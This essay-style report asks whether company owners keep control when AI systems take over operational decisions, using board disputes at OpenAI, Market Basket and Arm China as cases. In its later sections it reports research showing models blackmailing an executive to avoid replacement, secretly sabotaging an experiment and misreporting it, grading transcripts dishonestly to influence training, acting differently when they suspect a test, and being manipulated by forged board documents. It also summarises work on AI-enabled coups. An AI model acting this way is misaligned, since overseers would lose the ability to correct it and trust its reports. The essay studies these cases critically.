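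They also doubted that better information would make shareholders more watchful. An index fund that pays to study a company shares any gain with rival funds that own the same stock and paid nothing. They made an exception for when studying and voting cost almost nothing. AI tools may be lowering costs that far. This would strengthen the sceptics' case, because owners could then notice problems they now have no reason to look for.

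### Control through ordinary institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case for human control in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI systems will keep getting more capable, but they distinguish capability from power (the ability to change one's surroundings). A capable system gains power only if it gets the necessary access and permissions, which they think people can limit. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

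They don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would usually end up approving things without scrutiny, or the company would lose business to less careful competitors. They prefer methods that engineers already use. Under the principle of least privilege, for example, the pump maker's purchasing system could order parts but not sign leases. A circuit breaker could stop the system if a day's orders passed a set limit, and the company could arrange to cancel any order within 24 hours. Auditors could test the system before its first use and from time to time afterwards.

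Unlike a watchful director, an automatic limit works even if nobody has noticed a problem. But someone has to set the limit and resist pressure to raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge an "ever-present temptation" to let AI systems do larger tasks from end to end, but they expect the resulting risks to discourage companies from giving up too much control.

They cite the self-driving car industry as evidence that markets reward control. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, had the best safety record and led the market. Cruise, which was more aggressive, was about to close when they wrote. Uber had been forced to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They think safety helped cause these results. That is plausible, but they compared only four companies, and a car crash is much easier to notice than a planning system that slowly comes to favour its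 supplier. They also acknowledge that market discipline may come too late if the company using the AI is large enough to do enormous damage before it fails.

In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in May 2026 that organisations adopt AI slowly but attackers don't have to wait for them. The pump maker might take ten years to hand its factories to an AI system, but an operator could use AI in a proxy contest against it next spring. They also complained of "sclerosis in the federal government", which is a problem for an argument that relies partly on regulators.

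Narayanan (2026) has since stated the argument's limits more clearly in *What will be left for us to work on?*, telling a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that recursively improve themselves. In September Narayanan added that people don't need to check every task, as long as the whole process has enough points where they can exercise oversight. A fully autonomous loop of AI development could remove those points. A pump maker won't run such a loop, but it also needs people who can use its points of oversight, and it has very few of them once its planners have left.

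Companies could also keep all their ordinary institutions while AI systems made most of the decisions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan foresaw chief executives deferring to AI on most or all big decisions. If the post reports him fairly, even a leading sceptic expects much of the real authority in companies to shift to AI. He would still say people are in control, because they could stop deferring.

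### Why correction would have to fail

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe permanent disempowerment as a sequence in which people transfer important authority to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose any realistic way of getting it back. They write about humanity as a whole, but their reasoning applies to companies too. Delegation is only the first step. People may still have effective rights to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why these would fail, and evidence for one step doesn't prove the next.

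This is a fair demand, and much of the evidence for operational dependence doesn't meet it. For example, figures on how much code AI writes at Anthropic measure how much work the company has delegated, but they are weak evidence about whether it could take that work back. To show that the pump maker's owners had permanently lost control, one would have to explain why the directors couldn't hire new planners, why shareholders couldn't elect better directors, and why no buyer would take over the company and fix it.

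Sceptics usually answer the first of these by saying that the company could switch to a rival supplier. No law guarantees that one will exist, and competition helps only a company that can survive the switch. A rival's system might also give the board the same advice. Narayanan warns that scientific ideas become more alike when researchers use the same or similar models, and the same could happen to production plans.

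The sceptics also need to show that someone would both notice a problem and be able to fix it. Suppose, for illustration, that the pump maker's board has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a problem in time and, if it does, an 80 per cent chance of being able to fix it. The board then fails 36 per cent of the time. If the shareholders have the same chances, independently of the board, both fail about 13 per cent of the time. But if both rely on reports from the same AI system, so that either both notice or neither does, the chance that nobody fixes the problem rises to about 23 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise warn that safeguards can share vulnerabilities, and they discuss human dependence and the difficulty of detection as reasons why an off switch may not be enough.

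A loss of control over a company also shouldn't have to be permanent to count. Shareholders can lose a great deal before they regain control, since a new board can't simply take back a factory that the old one sold.

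## When legal rights and day-to-day control conflict, which prevails

The sceptics assume that owners and directors who have not been using their powers can start using them again. Few companies test this, because a dismissed chief executive usually accepts severance pay and leaves. At OpenAI, Market Basket and Arm China, the people running the business fought the dismissal, with very different results.

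### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's structure in November 2023 was different from today's, but a nonprofit's board already controlled the business, and no shareholder could remove its six directors. They were chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, but had no board seat. The board could fire Altman without anyone else's consent, but the company's roughly 770 employees could refuse to work.

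On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman in a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, removed Brockman as chair and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Microsoft found out only shortly before the public did. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that evening.

On Saturday investors and executives pressed the directors to take Altman back. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's finances, safety or security. The directors didn't explain the actual reason, so employees had little reason to side with them. Sutskever testified in 2025 that the directors also discussed an unsuccessful proposal that day to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company.

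Altman went to the office on Sunday to negotiate, wearing a visitor's badge. The talks failed. Murati wanted Altman back, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. Shortly before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group.

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who came. More than 700 people eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The letter did not change the board's legal authority. Four directors remained after Altman and Brockman had gone, and the three outsiders among them were still a majority.

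OpenAI's directors gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers. The directors' legal rights did win them two concessions. Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened.

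The staff's threat to leave was credible because Microsoft could offer them salaries and computing power, and its licence to much of OpenAI's technology would have let them continue nearly the same work. California law, which voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, also made leaving easier. Besides loyalty to Altman, employees had a financial motive. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale at risk.

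The directors lost even though they had acted within their broad discretion, according to the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board and gave its conclusions in March 2024. It also found that they hadn't expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever similarly said in his 2025 deposition that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

Testimony at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has given more detail about the directors' reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’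 OpenAI Chat With Musk*. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella testified that he never got clarity about Altman's supposed lack of candour, and called the dismissal "amateur city". If the directors had told employees on Friday what was in the memo, fewer might have signed on Monday, though the share sale and Microsoft's offer would still have given them reasons to sign.

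Sutskever, who changed sides, told the court that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, which is different from deciding that he had been wrong about Altman. A director who feels responsible for a company is easy to pressure by threatening its collapse. OpenAI's directors were freer than most to ignore such a threat because their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. An ordinary board, which has a duty to its shareholders, would find it even harder to let the business collapse over a matter of principle.

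### Market Basket, twice

In April 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld the dismissal of Arthur T. Demoulas as chief executive of the supermarket company Market Basket. The company had also dismissed him in 2014, but he later returned.

Two branches of the Demoulas family then owned the chain. In June 2014 a relative who had usually supported Arthur sided with Arthur's cousins, which gave them a majority of the shares. The cousins replaced two directors, and the new board majority dismissed Arthur for refusing to give the board information or meet with its members. Employees walked out for weeks, customers boycotted the stores and many suppliers refused to fill orders. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy.

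The cousins had the votes to keep Arthur out indefinitely, but their shares were losing value while the shelves stayed empty. In July he proposed that he and his three sisters buy them out. The two sides agreed in August on a price of $1.6 billion, all of it borrowed, and Arthur got his job back. He has always denied organising the walkout. The judge, Travis Laster, didn't believe him, partly because Arthur had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the cousins fired him.

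Unlike OpenAI's researchers, the supermarket workers had no rival waiting to hire them all. The cousins could end the dispute by selling, because they had a buyer. The walkout forced the cousins to negotiate, but Arthur got back in charge only through a purchase of shares. That purchase left him vulnerable because he held just 28.4 per cent of the stock, while his three sisters held 20.4 per cent each, or 61.2 per cent together.

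The sisters felt shut out of the business, and between 2019 and 2023 they put the three outside directors on the board. Arthur told these directors very little. He brought no other managers to board meetings, although the directors repeatedly asked to hear from them, and he never produced the budgets they wanted. In November 2024 one of his lieutenants told them about the purchase of a new store site minutes before the company announced it. Nobody thought he ran the stores badly. In 2024 one of the three directors, Steven Collins, gave him an A for managing the business and a D for his handling of the family and succession.

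In April 2025 the directors heard that Arthur's lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. Soon afterwards the company paid employees $15 million in bonuses to recognize the events of 2014, and Arthur didn't ask the board first. The directors concluded that he was preparing another walkout. They had already sounded out a possible interim chief executive, and now they hired lawyers and three public relations firms. They also formed a committee among themselves so that Arthur's one remaining ally on the board wouldn't hear their plans.

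On May 28 the board suspended Arthur with pay, along with his lieutenants, his children and his brother-in-law. Other executives took over the daily work. Over the following months, two of the suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company properties to rally employees, until the company got an injunction against them. Arthur paid for a publicity campaign that promoted a newspaper article calling for a boycott, and strangers sent the directors and the sisters death threats. But the stores stayed open. After mediation failed, the board dismissed Arthur on September 9. The finance chief became interim chief executive, and Laster found that the company was performing well.

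The directors had two advantages that the cousins had lacked. They suspended the likely organisers first, which made a walkout much harder to coordinate. Shareholders with 61.2 per cent of the votes also backed them, so one relative couldn't remove them by changing sides. It is less clear why thousands of employees who had risked their jobs for Arthur in 2014 didn't do so again, and the trial, which was about the directors' motives, didn't settle that.

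The court took more than seven months to rule, but the delay did the directors little harm because they were already running the company. By the trial, Arthur no longer disputed the board's legal power to dismiss him. He argued that the directors had acted in bad faith to benefit his sisters, and he had to prove it. Laster held that the directors could legitimately consider a chief executive's resistance to oversight even when the business was doing well. If Arthur had still been in his office with the stores at a standstill, the same delay could have ruined the company before the directors won.

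### The seal at Arm China

Arm, a British company, designs the processor technology in nearly all smartphones. In 2018 it sold 51 per cent of its Chinese business to investors led by the firm Hopu. The joint venture, Arm China, had the exclusive right to license Arm's designs in China. Allen Wu was its chairman and chief executive.

In June 2020 the board voted seven to one to dismiss Wu. Arm and Hopu accused him of conflicts of interest, including setting up an investment fund without telling them. Wu refused to leave. He was the company's registered legal representative, which under Chinese law let him act in its name, and he had its official seal. In China a company's seal on a document generally commits the company, much as an authorised signature does elsewhere. The authorities also normally expect the seal on an application to register a new legal representative, so the board needed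 it to remove Wu from that role.

Wu kept running the business. He announced through the company's own channels that he was still in charge, dismissed executives who had sided with the board, and went to court in the company's name. The owners' only serious threat was to withhold Arm's new designs. But China brought in about a fifth of Arm's revenue, so withholding the designs would have hurt Arm too, and it continued to supply them.

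The standoff lasted nearly 23 months. In late April 2022 the authorities in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative, and the board installed two new chief executives and replaced the seal. The board had the legal right to make these changes throughout, but that right was of little use until officials changed the register.

Wu held the company seal, which banks, courts and customers accepted as evidence of the company's consent, so he didn't need the support of most employees. He also never threatened to shut the company down. But he never made his position permanent. Altman returned with a board that had agreed to take him back, and Arthur Demoulas and his sisters bought their cousins' shares, while Wu was still relying on an outdated entry in the register when officials corrected it.

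### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A company that depends on a rented AI model faces a different conflict, because its supplier can withdraw the model and the supplier's government can order the supplier to do so. This happened to every customer of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations working on cyber defence. On June 12, a US government export control order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learnt of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users'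 nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic had day-to-day control of the models and publicly called the order a misunderstanding, but it complied the same day. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government hadn't published the order. Wu held out for almost two years against a board with a better legal claim. Anthropic probably gave in sooner because it had more to lose. The US government could fine the company or prosecute its staff, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility could also have disrupted its plans to sell shares to the public.

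The customers had almost no power. They could take future business elsewhere or complain, as more than a hundred technology and security executives did on June 14 in a letter to the administration (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Their contracts probably gave them little help, since most such agreements were not written with a government suspension in mind, according to Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026).

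Security teams suffered the clearest disruption. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that many companies had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems and test their defences. A writer at the technology site ServeTheHome described a development project that stopped because Anthropic's older Opus models were much less accurate at it. CXM (2026) quotes the British member of parliament Alistair Carns, who wrote that British hospitals had been trying out the model. These were tests and pilots, and no company is known to have had to stop its main business.

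Switching was easy for most customers because Anthropic's other models kept working. Gartner advised companies to decide for each task whether to use those models, move to OpenAI or Google, or pause, rather than accept Anthropic's automatic fallback. It warned that some work might have to go back to people because no weaker model could do it.

It is hard to tell how many customers changed suppliers. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), which is based on payments made with the company's own business cards, reports that total spending on AI platforms fell by 39 per cent from May to June, then more than doubled in July. Anthropic's share of that spending rose from 48 per cent in June to 68 per cent in July. Among software companies with significant spending on OpenAI or Anthropic, the share paying both fell from 26.8 to 15.4 per cent. This pattern is consistent with customers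 spending elsewhere during the suspension and then returning, but Slash doesn't attribute the changes to the suspension, and its figures vary widely from month to month. A newspaper article, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, does attribute most of a dip in Anthropic's revenue growth in June to the government's decision, and adds that growth has since recovered. These figures cover whole months, so they don't show how quickly customers moved.

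On June 26 the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique in Amazon's report, and Fable returned on July 1.

This was a mild test of dependence, because customers had used Fable for only three days, too short a time to forget how they had worked before. Even in its first month back, Fable made up only 6 per cent of the tokens (the units in which developers bill for text) that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. A company whose planners had left years earlier would have been in far more trouble, and Anthropic would have had to withdraw all its models to cause most of its customers that much trouble.

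Still, the suspension showed how quickly customers can lose access to models. They got no notice and had no part in the talks between Anthropic and the government that determined when they would get the models back. Forrester's *Total Recall* argues that their mistake was relying on a single supplier. Using several suppliers helps when one fails, but it would help much less if the government applied the same rule to every American developer. Anthropic warned that applying the standard behind the order across the industry would stop nearly all releases of new models.

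### When operational control won

In the four company disputes, operational control won where the people with legal rights would have lost the business before they could enforce them.

| Dispute | Pressure on the people with legal rights | What could enforce their rights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Nearly all staff ready to leave within days | Nothing, since courts don't order people to stay in a job | Chief executive returned after five days |
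| Market Basket, 2014 | Stores closed, bankruptcy close within weeks | Nothing, for the same reason | Chief executive returned after his family bought the other owners out |
| Market Basket, 2025 | Public campaign, but stores open | Already in charge, and a court later confirmed it | Dismissal stood |
| Arm China, 2020–22 | Company still trading under the dismissed chief executive | Officials who could change the register | Board regained control after nearly 23 months |

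The staff's ability to leave mattered most at OpenAI, and they could leave because another employer was ready to hire them. Workers at Market Basket in 2014 didn't need another employer because they expected to get their old jobs back and the owners were running out of time. The only condition common to both victories was a short deadline. Arm China was still selling licences under Wu, so its owners could wait, and they eventually won.

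Slow institutions helped only Wu. He had something that officials could replace, so he stayed in charge for as long as they delayed. A faster court would not have helped OpenAI's directors, because nobody disputed their right to dismiss Altman. They needed people to keep working, which a court couldn't ensure.

Preparation may also matter. OpenAI's directors began with no agreed successor who would stand by their decision, and had no explanation that satisfied the staff. Market Basket's directors in 2025 had executives ready to run the stores and had planned for the worst reaction they could imagine. But they also faced a weaker opponent than the cousins had faced, so planning doesn't fully explain their success.

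These cases are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often operational control prevails. They are well known because someone resisted dismissal, so they leave out the many boards that dismissed a chief executive without trouble. They also leave out boards that wanted to dismiss one but didn't dare, which would count as cases where operational control prevailed.

### Which conditions would hold for AI

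An AI system could meet the first of these conditions more easily than any workforce. OpenAI's employees had to circulate a letter and collect signatures, but thousands of copies of one model could all refuse the same instruction at once because they share the same training. If the pump maker's planning system did this, production would stop within days, and the directors would face the same kind of deadline as the owners of Market Basket did in 2014.

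Unlike employees, an AI system can't resign and take its knowledge elsewhere unless another operator wants to run it, and the people who own its computers can retrain it, replace it or switch it off. Refusing to work would mainly give the pump maker a reason to find another supplier, which would gladly take the work. So an AI system could probably do a lot of damage by stopping work, but it would find it hard to stop for long enough to bargain for its position.

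Wu's method, staying in place after dismissal, would suit an AI system better. Companies now prove their consent more often with passwords, digital signatures and access to bank accounts than with a seal. A system that held all of these could keep paying suppliers and signing orders after the board had voted to remove it, and outsiders might not notice. But Wu lasted because officials took so long to act. An AI system constantly needs electricity and computing power, and the firm supplying them could cut them off as soon as it accepted the board's word. This would be harder if the system could move itself to computers that nobody at the company knew about, or if an operator was paying for the computers.

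Public loyalty, which helped Arthur Demoulas so much in 2014, has also brought back an AI model once. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested loudly, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following February despite new protests from many of the same people. This suggests that users' attachment to a model can delay its owner's decisions, although the dispute was over a product, not control of a company.

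Suppliers meet more of the conditions than AI systems do. A developer has thousands of other customers, so losing one harms it far less than losing the model harms the customer. It can withdraw a model in an evening, while a lawsuit over the contract might take years. The supplier's power over the company depends on how long the company would need to find a replacement. Suppose losing the planning system costs the pump maker $5 million a week, and the supplier will restore it only in exchange for a veto that the directors expect to cost the company $30 million. The directors would do better to give in if a replacement takes twelve weeks, since holding out would cost $60 million, but they should refuse if it takes two weeks and holding out would cost $10 million.

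A court might later set aside a veto that a supplier obtained by such a threat, and the supplier's reputation would suffer. Courts can also sometimes order a supplier to honour a contract, whereas they can't order an employee to stay. Suppliers therefore have good reasons not to make crude threats, and no AI developer is known to have used one to take over a customer.

The nearest thing to an example is Microsoft's part in the OpenAI dispute. Its offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff turned their anger into an ultimatum that the directors couldn't withstand, even though Microsoft had no vote and didn't threaten to cut off computing power. A supplier may therefore be able to decide who runs a company by backing one side of an existing dispute, without demanding anything for itself.

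If AI agents had done most of OpenAI's research in November 2023, the directors could have let 700 employees leave and carried on, as long as they controlled the agents. The staff would have lost most of their leverage to the board and to whoever could shut the agents down. That would have included Microsoft, because the agents would have been running on its computers.

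## Whose aims would an AI system with authority serve

If the pump maker's directors let an AI system run the factories, they rely on its aims as well as its skill. The system might pursue a goal of its own, or serve its developer or one ambitious executive. It might also do exactly what the directors asked and still ruin the company. People who worry about AI in companies disagree about which of these is the main danger. Each danger depends partly on the system's competence, because a system that can't run a company is unlikely to keep control of it for anyone.

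### Running a simulated company

In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) put each of 16 AI models in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company began with $1 million and no customers. The model set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large customers, and its score was the cash left at the end. If the money ran out, the run stopped. The model couldn't see how satisfied customers were or what they would pay, and had to infer both from cancellations, complaints and social media posts. Competitors kept improving, and customers' tastes changed.

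Each model ran the company three times.

| | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |
| Simple fixed rule, no AI model | $15.8 million | Not reported |

Of the other 12 models, eight finished their best run with less than $80,000, and four went bankrupt in every run. The fixed rule, which beat them all, kept prices constant, concentrated on a few kinds of customer and adjusted capacity to match recent use. The comparison favors the rule, because the researchers tried many versions of it in the simulator and reported the best one. Developers have also released stronger models since.

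Reliability is a bigger problem for a board than the average score. GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied the company's money elevenfold in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Results also depended heavily on the software that connected the model to the company. Both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when they used the coding tools their own developers sell.

Two of the three most successful models ended up with no customers. Claude Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers by the middle of its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had wound its customer base down to zero by day 420. The score counted only cash, so a company with cash but no customers could score well. The pump maker's directors could get a similar result if they judged a system on next year's cash, even if the system had no hidden aims.

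### Shops, a café and a boardroom coup

People also try to fool agents that run real businesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by "Claudius", a version of Claude. In its first phase the shop lost money, and employees talked Claudius into selling metal cubes at a loss. Andon Labs, a start-up, set up the shop with Anthropic. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the start-up's agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from people.

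Newer models and better tools largely ended the shop's loss-making weeks. Anthropic found that procedures, such as having Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price, helped a lot. A supervising agent with the title of chief executive, "Seymour Cash", helped much less. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic notes that they shared many blind spots.

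Claudius also once gave the post of chief executive to a human employee called Mihir. During a vote on what to name the new chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the organisation had backed a particular name. Claudius believed the claim, then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one and announced that Mihir had won. The people overseeing the project had to take back control.

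In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal let Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom, where nearly 70 journalists tried to get things for free. The first version, which used an older model, cut every price to zero after a journalist cited a company rule that didn't exist. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and had soon lost more than $1,000.

The second version used a newer model and had Seymour, another AI agent, as its boss. For a while it refused to lower its prices. Then the reporter Katherine Long showed it a fake document stating that the business was a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement", along with fake minutes of a board meeting at which the directors had suspended Seymour's approval powers and all profit-making sales. The two agents discussed it, Seymour accepted the decision, and everything was free again.

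Seymour gave up its powers on the orders of a board that Long had made up. Sceptics say an AI chief executive should do this when its board tells it to, but an obedient system serves whoever can convince it that they have the right to give orders. In the Tracki case, a Delaware judge had a forensic expert and seven months to spot a forged consent, while an agent that runs a business might have to decide in minutes whether a document is genuine.

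Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent had lost track of its instructions as its conversation history filled up. They also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313* classifies the episode as an unintentional failure of capability, which seems right, since nothing suggests that either agent was trying to lose the money.

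Later agents have had more authority. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a boutique in San Francisco under an agent called Luna. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Luna chose the stock, prices, opening hours, supplier contracts and two employees. It still made odd decisions, as the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests. Another agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no stove, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

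Luna told Sherwood News that it owned and operated the shop, with a board of advisers at Andon Labs. It can't own anything, and Andon Labs can presumably replace it. By the three tests of control, Luna makes most of the decisions, while the people at Andon Labs choose who makes them and can undo many of them.

### Models that faced replacement

The power to replace an AI system is only useful if the system doesn't resist. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported a test in which 16 models from several developers each handled email for a simulated company. In the main scenario, the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction, and an executive was about to replace the model. The model had come across a damaging secret about that executive.

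In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so 80 per cent of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick never did. In another scenario, every model leaked confidential documents to a supposed competitor at least sometimes. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, the models almost never misbehaved. Explicit instructions not to do these things helped, but Claude Opus 4 still used blackmail in 37 per cent of runs.

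These scenarios were artificial: the researchers had ruled out acceptable ways for a model to achieve its goal and adjusted the details until certain Claude models misbehaved. Anthropic knew of no such case outside a test. However, the artificiality may have made the models behave better than they would in a real situation. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs it classified as real and 6.5 per cent of those it classified as a test. Anthropic cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect its actual assessment of the situation.

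*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced the behaviour to a gap in training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models used ordinary chat, which gave them little guidance for work as agents. The researchers think the models treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted like the AI characters in the fiction they had learnt from.

Their attempts to fix this show why a good test score can mislead. Training on thousands of scenarios similar to the test, in which the model behaved well, cut misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. But training on such scenarios could improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas,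 produced an equally good test score and better results on a broader assessment.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in this test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The result is weak evidence for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained both on similar scenarios. Anthropic says it did not train later models this way, but the test has been public since 2025, so they may have learnt about it in other ways. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and leaking scenarios on models from several developers and found only refusals, some cut off by a length limit. It concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios.

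### New scenarios in 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such scenarios. They placed recent models in simulated workplaces where another AI system played the people, and ran each main scenario 20 times per model.

In one scenario, each model worked at an AI laboratory where managers had decided to go ahead with an experiment on another AI system despite the model's objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one run, it secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported that it had run normally, and admitted the truth only when a manager asked very precise questions. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once, and the ten other models never did. Several of those ten often blocked or changed the work without permission but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 runs.

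Claude models did worst when they graded other models. Lynch and colleagues gave them transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed its instructions, so the correct answer was always no. When five Claude models were told that a "no" would help train future models not to refuse, they answered wrongly in 62 to 86 per cent of cases. When the researchers reversed the consequence, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate on the same transcripts fell from 74 to 3 per cent. Models from other developers were wrong much less often, though the researchers had picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

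A director might well sympathise with these objections. But a board can't supervise a system that hides what it has done, and the grading results suggest that a second AI system might not report the concealment. If the pump maker's planning system opposed closing a factory and the monitoring system agreed with it, both could tell the directors that the closure was going ahead when it wasn't.

The rates don't measure how often this would happen in a real company. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures on purpose and refined the scenarios against particular models, so they warn against using the results to rank models. By the statistical method they used, a model that never misbehaved in twenty runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16 per cent.

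Models may also have recognised the tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs at the laboratory, but it hid its interference at about the same rate in the other eight. In separate work the researchers cite, suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test raised its blackmail rate in the 2025 scenario from zero to about 7 per cent. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test, but 7 per cent is still far below Claude Opus 4's rate of 96 per cent.

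### Organisations made up of AI agents

If a company gave several AI agents authority, their conduct might depend on the rules they worked under as well as on the model. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, simulated governments in which AI agents acted as institutions such as the treasury and parliament. The simulations used three simplified sets of rules, labelled communist, socialist and US federal, which differed in how they distributed and checked power. An AI judge looked for abuses of authority and exchanges of favours, and counted a run as corrupt if it found at least one clear case.

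When Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled every role, the judge found such corruption in none of the runs under the socialist rules, 10 per cent of those under the communist rules and 60 per cent of those under the federal rules. For GPT-5 mini the figures were 30, 75 and 42 per cent. The socialist rules spread authority widely and relied on collective oversight. Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that structure usually matters more than the choice of model, except when a model is capable enough to abuse its position under any rules.

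That exception is doubtful. The model that was corrupt in every run, Qwen 3.5 4B, is very small and much less capable than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judging by the percentages, each combination of model and rules was also run only about ten times, and the labels are not evidence about real governments. The result still gives the pump maker a reason to care whether one system, from any supplier, can propose, approve and check the same decision.

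Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, studied how AI agents use an office that controls a scarce resource. Each simulated world had six identical agents and ran for 25 days. The agents used energy every day and earned more by solving computer security problems, but only three problems were available each day. The agents elected a leader. In six worlds the leader assigned the problems. In another six the leader had only a title, and a program assigned the problems at random.

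Work and energy were shared less equally when leaders controlled the work, by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those leaders gave themselves more of the work, and agents traded votes for access to work three times, which never happened under powerless leaders. But leaders who controlled the work also left it unassigned less often, and the longest any agent went without work was shorter.

In four more worlds, running out of energy had no effect. The agents almost stopped giving energy to each other, but they traded votes for access five times and contested 89 elections. They kept competing for control of the work even though their survival no longer depended on it. Nobody had told them to seek office, but they had few options besides elections, which would encourage them to run. The samples were very small.

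### Taking control without much help

A person seeking power doesn't need an AI system with aims of its own, and may prefer one that simply obeys. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a few people could use AI to seize a country. Its summary of the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum starts from the fact that even dictators rely on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials better than people can, a leader wouldn't need those people's consent.

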